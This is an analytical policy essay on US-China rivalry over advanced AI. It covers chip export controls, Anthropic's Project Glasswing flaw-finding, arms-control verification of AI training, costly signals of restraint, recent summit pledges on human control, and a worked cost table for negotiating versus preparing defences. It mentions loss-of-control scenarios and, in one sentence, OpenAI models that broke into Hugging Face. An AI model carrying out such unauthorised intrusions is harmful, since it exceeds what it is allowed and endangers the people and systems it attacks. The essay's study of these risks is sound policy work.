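A defence against a forecast threat can also change the threat. The U.S. Intelligence Community expects rivals to study Golden Dome, the missile shield Trump has ordered, and use what they learn to shape their own missiles. It also thinks Chinese officials probably fear that the shield would make Washington quicker to use force in a crisis. The same security dilemma applies here, so the shield may eventually face a larger threat than its designers planned for.

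### Slowing the rival with export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Such controls may give a government more time to build its defences. In the four-year example, suppose the threat has a 25% chance of arriving within three years. If controls delay the rival by a year, the chance that the threat arrives before the defence is ready falls from 35% to 25%. If ministers respond by starting the work a year later, the chance returns to 35%.

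It is hard to tell how much time the American controls have gained. China lags by seven months on average. Supporters of the controls can say that it would otherwise have caught up, and critics can say that the gap should have widened. Moonshot's forecast is better evidence. The company expects that losing its overseas computing would at least double the time between its major releases, which suggests that tighter controls could delay a leading lab by at least several months.

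Chip controls can also shorten the delay they create. The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that America's lead in AI, including chip design, is driving other powers to build their own AI industries. Chinese companies that can't buy American chips have another reason to develop domestic ones, and once those are good enough, Washington will lose most of its ability to slow the companies down. The controls are less useful against a model that already exists, because running a model takes far less compute than training it. Beijing may also see them as an attempt to hold back its whole economy.

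### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview partly to give defenders a head start. Under Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software used the model to look for flaws before attackers had anything as good. If Chinese models stay four to eight months behind in hacking, the head start over China is about that long.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

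Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and, by 22 May, had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, because developers usually have 90 days before a flaw is made public.

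By November, that expectation looked doubtful. The security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, of which only 217 were marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. The whole project had produced more than 217 fixes, since Mozilla alone had made more than that, so *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) is wrong to give 217 as the project's total. The records cover open-source software and leave out much of what partners repaired in their own code.

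They may not be complete even for open-source software. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs in September, while its detailed list showed 202. He also found that Claude had called 91.5% of one set of flaws serious, but the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check his comparison against Anthropic's list.

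In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. CAISI's tests do not settle this, because Mythos did best on the one that measured how well models turn known flaws into attacks.

Even on the most generous count, open-source maintainers are fixing flaws far more slowly than AI finds them. The speed of this defence now depends largely on how long it takes to repair software and get users to install the repairs. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have put $5 billion and 20,000 engineers into Lightwell, a programme that fixed over 400 flaws in widely used Java software in about four months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. A government that pays only for searching will have a longer list of unrepaired flaws, which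 would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

Such a list could also worry a rival. If an American company knew of thousands of unpublished flaws in software that Chinese banks use, the Chinese government might suspect it of stockpiling them for attacks. Repairing open-source software should reduce that worry, because Chinese users can install the same repairs.

### Planning for functions

Capability-based planning starts from what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, rather than from the event it thinks most likely. Mengesha and colleagues apply the method to AI, defining each ability as an action and a target. Pairing "contain" with "compute", for example, gives the ability to cut off a dangerous model's computing power. They propose rating 65 abilities against 28 scenarios, which cover loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and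 cyberattacks. They chose the scenarios to be as varied as possible, rather than for their likelihood.

For each combination, raters ask whether the ability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then score how much it would help and how much it would harm others. Officials can use these ratings to look for abilities that help in most futures or matter only in the worst ones.

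The method's main advantage is that officials can agree on what to prepare even if they disagree about when AGI will arrive. In a pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules for choosing priorities. The raters thought a government could improvise only one of the 13 abilities they assessed. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government that had prepared 11 of them might still fail. Mengesha and colleagues recommend deciding now which institution would lead in each type of crisis, which costs very little and does not threaten rivals. The rankings are tentative because the pilot covered only a fifth of the abilities and no more than two people rated each one.

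Leaving out probabilities is a problem when money is short, because the full list of capabilities would exceed any realistic budget. The method also does not show when to start paying for a capability that takes years to build, so officials still have to compare how much warning they would have with how long preparation would take. The choice of scenarios can also act as a hidden forecast. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards that danger.

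### Riding out the transition

The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published at RAND in April 2026, would protect the American AI industry and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. It is not a plan to win the AI race or to slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller drew on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

The Cold War comparison is also the best argument for the strategy. Neither superpower could gain by striking first, because the other would still have enough weapons to retaliate. Likewise, a rival has less reason to attack an AI industry that would keep working, or to exploit a short lead over a country that could withstand the harm and respond. Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, makes a related proposal in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He would disperse, conceal and harden AI facilities, train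 the population to cope with disruption, and have Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He prefers this to deterring AI projects with threats of sabotage, which he thinks would leave both sides ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence.

Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and faster in some fields than in others. If AI instead improved explosively within a few months, a country might not have time to recover from one blow before the next. Protection is also expensive, partly because training is harder when chips are spread out. The steps that protect an AI industry from attack also make the industry harder to observe. A rival that can no longer count another country's data centres may assume the worst about what is in them, and it may see weapons built to counter its own as preparation for an attack.

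### Planning for the worst

Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that leaders rarely choose their crises. The attacks of September 2001, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's plans. Officials could foresee many of the trends behind these events, but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms those trends might take. Chorev and Predd expect AI to be even more disruptive, and think some ideas that now seem unnecessary will look obvious afterwards. Preparing a plan in advance takes little effort compared with the time leaders lose if they have to invent one during a crisis.

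Preparing for the worst case has no clear limit, because a worse one can always be imagined. Suppose ministers can afford only one of two defences. The first would prevent 30 units of damage in a moderate attack, which has a 30% chance of happening, so it prevents 9 units on average. The second would prevent 300 units in a catastrophic attack, which averages 3 units if the chance of catastrophe is 1% and 15 if it is 5%. Ministers who always prepare for the worst would buy the second defence without asking which probability is more accurate, even though the first prevents more damage on average if the chance is 1%.

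A rival may also be unable to tell whether a government is preparing for the worst case or trying to bring it about. Officials can rehearse for a cyberattack on their own power grid without causing much alarm, but if they respond to the worst case with a crash programme to build AGI first, the rival may start one too. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues suggests a more limited approach. The only abilities they found that were specific to the most extreme scenarios were those needed to contain a dangerous model by controlling its compute, its deployment, the infrastructure it runs on or the model itself. A government could prepare those powers at home without building anything that threatens another country.

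## Negotiating over a capability that is hard to observe

The ministers in the invented case could also talk to the rival. They could ask it to accept a limit, such as a ceiling on the size of its data centres, or to slow down, for example by waiting six months between large training runs. They could ask only to see more of the programme, through inspections or shared test results. Or they could leave the programme alone and try to make each side less afraid of what the other will do with the finished AI.

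Which of these matters most depends on the source of the danger. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the worst period is the one before AGI, when neither government knows what the other has and either could miscalculate. On that view, seeing more of a rival's programme is valuable even without a limit. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that the danger is speed, because racing companies cut corners on safety and security. If he is right, inspections help only if they lead somebody to slow down.

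### Talking before anyone knows what to limit

Governments have sometimes agreed on limits before they had much to give up. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither had done.

The United States and the Soviet Union missed a similar chance to ban missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. In 1970 the United States, which was ahead in this technology, proposed a ban with inspections that Moscow was sure to refuse. Moscow proposed a ban that would have let it go on testing and catch up. The two sides left these warheads out of their 1972 agreement, and within a few years the Soviet Union was putting them on missiles larger than the American ones. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

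Early design choices also affect what anyone can check later. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who contributed to the collection, point out that military missiles and space rockets were deployed in the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s, armed forces had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos while space agencies kept their rockets above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart. The armed forces did this to help their missiles survive an attack, not to help arms control. Governments could deliberately build such differences into military AI, but that will get harder as armies adopt more of it.

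The main objection to early talks is that nobody yet knows what to limit. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Several major powers, including Germany and France, did not join when others renewed the ban in 1907, and both sides bombed cities from the air in the First World War. A ceiling on training compute could also fail to limit what AI can do, because labs can improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem.

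Talks may also give the rival time to catch up. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind. Washington now believes the terms on which China joined the World Trade Organization disadvantaged American companies. But talks help the rival catch up only if the other side suspends some of its own actions while they last. In November 2026, Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips three days before Trump met Xi. The objection is much stronger against a slowdown, because if American labs paused for six months and Chinese labs did not, China could make up most of its lag of six to nine months.

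### How much inspection is enough

In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why arms control is so rare, when both sides could save money by arming less. They concluded that the problem is inspection, because the visits that reveal cheating can also show an enemy what a country has and how to attack it. A deal requires a level of inspection thorough enough to catch cheating but limited enough to be safe, and often no such level exists.

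Saddam Hussein had reason to worry that weapons inspections could be used to spy on him. In January 1999, a few weeks after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the UN inspections there to eavesdrop on his security services.

Suppose the rival has 100 data centres, one of which may hold a forbidden project. The ministers will sign a treaty only if inspectors would have at least a 70% chance of finding it. The rival will open no more than 30 sites, because inspectors would learn what to sabotage. If all the sites look alike from outside, inspectors who visit 30 of them have a 30% chance of finding the project, so the ministers will not sign. If only 20 sites have enough power to run it, the inspectors can visit all 20 and should find it, provided they can recognise it.

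### The dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain why inspectors would struggle to recognise a forbidden AI project without learning too much else. One is how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The other is how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell its uses apart? | Is it used throughout the economy? | Consequence for inspections |
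|---|---|---|---|
| Ships and aircraft | Usually | Yes | Outsiders can count the military ones without going inside |
| Nuclear technology | Often not | No | Inspectors must go inside, but learn little about anything else |
| AI | Rarely | Yes | Inspectors must go inside, and could learn a great deal about everything else |

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about the country's tanks. To check a limit on a frontier model, however, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owners use it. If the same model serves banks, hospitals and the army, the inspectors would learn about all three. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors.

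AI may also push other weapons into the dead zone. A warship normally needs crew quarters, which help observers identify it. Vaynman and Volpe imagine a civilian cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers, which would look like any other cargo ship.

One proposal is to make military AI recognisable instead of limiting AI in general. The leading states and companies would form a small cartel that sets rules for its members and stricter ones for everybody else. Members might put a digital watermark in every military system, run such systems on special chips or separate networks, and require them to explain their decisions in a form that people can audit. Countries that wanted to buy advanced military AI from a member, or to be protected by one, would also have to follow the rules.

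Companies might join for commercial reasons. When the United States was deciding whether to ratify the treaty banning chemical weapons, its chemical industry stood to lose up to $600 million a year if shut out of regulated markets. Governments are big customers for AI and could make membership a condition of military contracts.

A watermark identifies only the systems whose owners choose to mark them, which weakens the plan. A state that wanted to cheat would leave the mark off and describe the system as civilian, and anyone can download an open-weight model and adapt it without telling the cartel. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel could work only if cheating brought small and short-lived advantages, and if being first to AGI did not allow a state to eliminate its adversaries. Their proposal therefore suits ordinary military AI much better than superintelligence, which supporters of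 a preventive attack fear.

### What inspectors could check in chips and data centres

Other researchers have proposed that inspectors check the hardware and learn as little as possible about the models. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a system in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. Developers would keep records that let an inspector confirm which training run had produced each snapshot. Governments would also track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

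Such a system could catch a large violation by checking very few chips. If a lab used 5% of its registered chips for a forbidden training run, an inspector who examined 60 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Even if the lab owned 100,000 chips, the inspector would need to examine only 60 of them. That would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off a good deal. But if the lab ran the project on unregistered chips, the inspector could not find it by examining any number of registered ones.

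The register is therefore the weak point. Huawei secretly obtained dies from TSMC despite export controls already in force. A treaty starting in 2027 would also have to account for millions of chips already installed, many of them smuggled. Future chips are easier to track because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to verify rules on large-scale AI. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat every method in use. But engineers have not yet built or seriously tested much of the equipment. Each side would also worry that the other had rigged the monitoring devices to spy on it or switch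 off its chips.

Current research suggests that inspectors could one day verify a limit on the size of training runs at declared sites. They would find it much harder to verify what a finished model is for, because copies are easy to hide and a unit that plans cyberattacks can use the same model as a company that tests its own defences.

### The Iran deal and breakout time

In 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The parties bargained over breakout time, meaning how long Iran would take to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the limits. They did not need to agree on what Iran intended, which the American estimate of 2007 had failed to settle. Before the deal, American officials thought breakout would take two or three months. They wanted it to take at least a year, so that inspectors could notice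 and governments could respond in time.

The negotiators translated that one-year target into limits on equipment and material. Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. It could enrich to no more than 3.67%, far below the about 90% normally used in bombs. It also had to give up about 98% of its enriched uranium and keep no more than 300 kilograms.

A rough calculation shows how these limits fit together. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and a bomb's worth of uranium takes about 5,000 of them. The stock that Iran could keep would have saved it about 900. Each old centrifuge did roughly 0.8 units a year, so the time Iran needed was about

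(5,000 − 900) ÷ (5,060 × 0.8) ≈ 1 year.

With twice as many centrifuges, Iran would have needed only six months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Negotiators could therefore trade limits on centrifuges against limits on the uranium stockpile and still know how much warning they would get.

IAEA inspectors checked that Iran kept to the limits, using cameras, seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. They also monitored uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so a secret plant would have needed secret sources of uranium and parts. Yukiya Amano, then head of the agency, said in 2017 that his inspectors were spending 3,000 days a year in Iran and had fitted about 2,000 seals. Inspectors had less access to places that Iran had not declared. If Iran objected to a visit, the two sides had up to 24 days to settle the dispute, which was long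 enough for Iran to remove some kinds of evidence, though probably not traces of uranium.

Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal's limits when Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions. He objected that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years, and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then broke them one after another, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, put the breakout time at about 12 days.

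For more than three years, the nuclear deal with Iran kept the country about a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. That three-year period is longer than most official estimates of how long the June 2025 bombing delayed Iran's program. Critics can fairly say that the deal only postponed the problem, because its terms had expiry dates. It also had no protection against a change of government in Washington.

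### A breakout time for AI

The closest equivalent for AI would be the time a state needs to train a model with a particular dangerous ability, using the chips it has declared. Suppose the training takes 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. The 81,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated at Huawei's Horinger campus would need about six months. If a treaty limited each site to a tenth of that size, a single site would need almost five years, although a state could link several together.

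Physics fixes the amount of enrichment a bomb needs, but the computation an AI model needs for a given ability falls as labs find better methods. If the same ability took a third as much computing a year later, Horinger could produce it in two months instead of six. A state that stole the weights would need no training time. Nobody knows in advance how much training would produce a model able to black out a city.

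A treaty with fixed numerical limits would therefore soon permit what it was supposed to prevent, so negotiators would have to revise the limits often, perhaps every year, and tie them to tests of what models can do. AI has no measure yet that is as stable as breakout time. CAISI's estimate of China's lag in months is a useful start, but it doesn't measure how quickly a Chinese lab could develop a particular ability after leaving a treaty.

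### Demonstrating restraint

If a limit cannot be verified, a government can still try to convince others that it would not abuse its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. The paper presents this reassurance as self-interested, because a less frightened rival is less likely to attack.

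They distinguish four kinds of costly signal, following the political scientist Kai Quek. The last three examples in the table are invented.

| Signal | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever happens later | Destroying a valuable cyber weapon |
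| Instalment costs | At intervals in future, whatever happens | Paying for foreign inspectors at its own data centres every year |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the money by keeping its word | Building data centres abroad that pay for themselves only if relations stay peaceful |

Powerful AI weakens all these signals because it would shift power so far that a government could gain more by breaking a promise than it would lose. The same commitment problem underlies the case for preventive attack. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 1,000 units by dominating its rivals and lose 50 in reputation by breaking a promise. It would make the promise, wait until it had the AI, and then break it. Patell and Guest add that American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

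Leaders also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Even if a signal proved that today's president is restrained, the next one might not be, and the same president might become more aggressive once dominance was within reach. Other governments recently saw one American president cancel another's commitment to the Iran deal.

A real rival would be uncertain, which makes restraint look more practical. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that AI can give one country a decisive advantage. If it can, they see a 50% chance that the United States will gain that advantage first, and if the United States does, a 50% chance that it will use the advantage to destroy their government. Together, these estimates imply a 12.5% chance that their government will be destroyed this way. If American reassurance halves only the chance that the United States would use its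 advantage to do so, the overall risk falls to about 6%. That might be enough to keep Beijing from attacking, even though it still doesn't trust Washington.

Patell and Guest also propose that developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules governing their models' behaviour, and that the government change how its staff may use the most powerful systems. A later administration could reverse either measure. Guarantees that made domination physically difficult would be more reliable, but some of those they discuss depend on technology that doesn't exist.

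### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in 2024. The Los Angeles Times, citing four people who were there, reported that the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Even so, the two governments agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

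The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing AI talks with China until Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they told their officials to set up a channel for further talks on AI, according to CNAS. Reuters' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026) reports that American officials wanted labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks. By mid-September no official talks had taken place, according to a Financial Times article that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic.

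The September summit in Washington produced the clearest results. The White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. But the White House did not say when the channel would open, and the Greek technology site InfoCom noted that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other.

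Such a channel could be useful even without inspections. If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese bank instead, Beijing would have wanted to know at once whether Washington had ordered it. But the channel would help only if the other government answered, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

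Trump, who had ruled out slowing down, said the United States was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. CAISI's tests suggested a lead of six to eight months. A president who believes his lead is large and safe has little reason to trade it for a limit on both sides, much as American leaders had little reason to give up multiple warheads in 1970.

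Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, Bessent announced an agreement on military AI, but he described it in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the decision to start a war.

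Trump's "joint guardrails" were even vaguer. He said only that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). Xi was just as general, calling for more coordination against AI's safety risks and saying AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

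| Meeting | What both governments described | What American officials added | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on AI | Trump had discussed guardrails with Xi | When the talks would start |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | The United States would not slow down | When to use the channel and what to share |
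| Shenzhen, November 2026 | More cooperation on AI safety | People must take part in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | Which decisions count, and how anyone would check |

Checking the military pledge would require inspecting command systems, which neither army would allow. The pledge falls in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, so for now it gives neither country much assurance about the other, though it may give officers in both countries an argument for keeping people in charge.

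### Are safety talks a way to spy?

Chinese officials reportedly suspect that Washington uses safety proposals to find out what Chinese AI can do and where it is vulnerable. This claim deserves some caution because it comes from unnamed insiders quoted by Svab in The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese Communist Party. But a former American official has given Beijing good reason to suspect this. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, said in July that Washington learns about China's "successes and failures" in AI through talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She also said that a country that cuts itself off from its rival cannot understand the rival's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

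A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has expressed a different fear, that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technology. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a Korea Times opinion article, argues that the two governments should therefore give up on a grand bargain and try to learn more about each other's fears and safety work. Only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the previous year. If all ten did so, Americans would learn something useful and China would reveal few secrets.

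The Chinese and American governments both have some reason to want an agreement on AI. *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that China's spy chief warned in a September article that runaway AI could threaten the Party's control, and that an American official said this matched private thinking in Xi's government. The newspaper also reports that Trump's team is divided over whether to negotiate at all, and that top officials doubt anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. Their doubts are reasonable for a limit on AI itself, but a shared test method or a channel for reporting incidents would need much less checking.

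### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring more countries into the discussion. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that people must always keep control of AI, and proposed an agreement called the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

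The compact is only a proposal. Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of the largest economies, will sign it at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). G20 declarations need every member's consent and are not legally binding. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Burnham said earlier in November that getting Washington and Beijing to agree on supervising AI "feels challenging", according to Hornung's *Burnham* (2026).

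Independent checks would do the most to help other countries verify the compact, but the four aims do not specify who the experts would be or what they could see. Burnham has offered other governments the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. Smaller countries that cannot test frontier models themselves might welcome the help. Beijing may be less willing to open its unreleased models to an institute that tested Kimi K3 jointly with the American government.

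## Choosing between diplomacy and preparation

The ministers in the invented case have decided not to attack, so they can wait, negotiate, prepare defences, or negotiate and prepare at the same time. Their officials estimate the financial cost and damage to the country from each choice, both if the rival's programme becomes a real threat and if it doesn't. All the numbers are invented.

| Choice | Cost if the threat is real | Cost if it is not |
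|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 60 | 5 |
| Prepare | 40 | 20 |
| Do both | 30 | 15 |

Talks cost little and prevent some of the damage. Defences prevent more of it, but ministers have to pay for them even if no threat appears. The officials assume that if the threat isn't real, talks would reveal this early enough for ministers to cancel some of the defence work. In that case, doing both costs less than building defences without talks.

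If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, the average costs are:

- Wait: 100*p*
- Negotiate: 60*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 55*p*
- Prepare: 40*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 20*p*
- Do both: 30*p* + 15(1 − *p*) = 15 + 15*p*

Suppose first that ministers can't both negotiate and prepare, perhaps because the same few experts would have to run the talks and design the defences. Waiting has a lower expected loss than negotiating when 100*p* is less than 5 + 55*p*, or when *p* is below 5/45 (about 11%). Negotiating has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between that value and 15/35 (about 43%), and preparing has the lowest above that.

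If ministers can do both, they should never prepare without talking. Doing both also beats negotiating alone once *p* is above 10/40, or 25%.

| Probability that the threat is real | Wait | Negotiate | Prepare | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **5** | 7.75 | 21 | 15.75 |
| 20% | 20 | **16** | 24 | 18 |
| 30% | 30 | 21.5 | 26 | **19.5** |
| 50% | 50 | 32.5 | 30 | **22.5** |

In an earlier example, a search that found nothing left a suspicion of about 15% if the search was good and 26% if it was poor. Ministers should just negotiate at 15%, but also prepare at 26%. A wrong choice between these options makes little difference near the threshold. At 26%, the expected loss is 19.3 from negotiating alone and 18.9 from doing both, compared with 26 from waiting.

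Ministers who can't agree on any probability could choose the option they would regret least in the worst case. If they wait and the threat is real, they lose 70 more than they would have by doing both. If they only negotiate, they could lose 30 more than necessary. If there is no threat, they lose 20 more by only preparing than by waiting, and 15 more by doing both. Doing both is therefore the best choice under this rule. But ministers who followed the rule would do both even if the chance of a threat were 1%, when waiting would clearly be better.

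### When defences hurt or help the talks

Visible preparation may wreck the talks. If ministers were sure it would, preparing alone would be better than doing both, which would add 5 in wasted diplomacy to the full cost of the defences. The thresholds would again be 11% and 43%. If preparation had an even chance of wrecking the talks, doing both would be the best choice only above 40%.

Defences could also frighten the rival into building something it hadn't planned. Suppose the chance of a real threat is 30%, and a visible defence programme would raise it to 50%. The expected loss from negotiating while building defences would then be 22.5, slightly more than the 21.5 from negotiating without them, even if the defences worked and the talks survived.

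Preparation may instead give the rival a reason to bargain, since the rival gives up less by limiting a weapon that would face good defences. If this reduced the cost of doing both from 30 to 20 when the threat is real, the threshold for doing both would fall from 25% to 20%. Cheaper defences would lower the threshold more, to about 14% if doing both still cost 30 when the threat is real but 10 instead of 15 when there is no threat. That favours defences with other uses, such as repairing hospital software.

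NATO tried both approaches at once in December 1979, when it decided to put 572 American intermediate-range missiles in western Europe in response to new Soviet ones, and offered to negotiate limits. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. They came back in 1985, and in December 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Historians disagree about how much the agreement owed to the American missiles and how much to Gorbachev. Preparation interrupted the talks for more than a year, but it may later have helped them succeed. NATO could also offer to remove its missiles as part of a deal, whereas no government would offer to restore flaws it had fixed in its hospital software.

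Any deal needs some preparation to work. Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone AI, which wrote a government-commissioned assessment of catastrophic AI risk in 2024. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they predict that a deadly AI accident will push the two leaders into an emergency agreement. They want Washington to develop ways to enforce one now, because it could not yet confirm that China was complying. Their scenario, a month-long blackout that kills two million people, is speculation. But verification tools take time to build, and they would be just as useful if a smaller scare brought the leaders together.

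### What officials choose in exercises

RAND runs exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players act as the American president's most senior security advisers. Someone plays the national security adviser and leads the discussion. The players consider options that their staff present, then recommend one to the president.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support after passing a performance threshold that it claims amounts to AGI.

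The players had to decide whether to believe either claim. They also debated what was holding American companies back, and often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation. Some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Players' recommendations depended largely on three beliefs. One concerned whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who thought it would were more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

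Players also differed in how they weighed the threat from China against the threat from AI itself. Those who worried more about falling behind wanted to counter China's programme or speed up America's. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

The third issue was how much time the players had, which depended partly on what they meant by AGI. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Players who disagreed about the definition could therefore also disagree about whether to skip legal reviews or consultation with allies.

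In terms of the ministers' table, the players were arguing mostly about costs, so more intelligence on the rival's programme would not settle the argument. Someone who thinks that losing the race means permanent domination would put the cost of waiting far above 100. With that cost at 1,000 and the other figures unchanged, waiting would be best only if the chance of a threat was below about 0.5%.

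RAND reported in March 2026 on another scenario, Cyber Surprise, in which players tended to prefer forceful responses. They also faced a dilemma over disclosure, similar to the ministers' dilemma over disclosing the weak points in their power grid.

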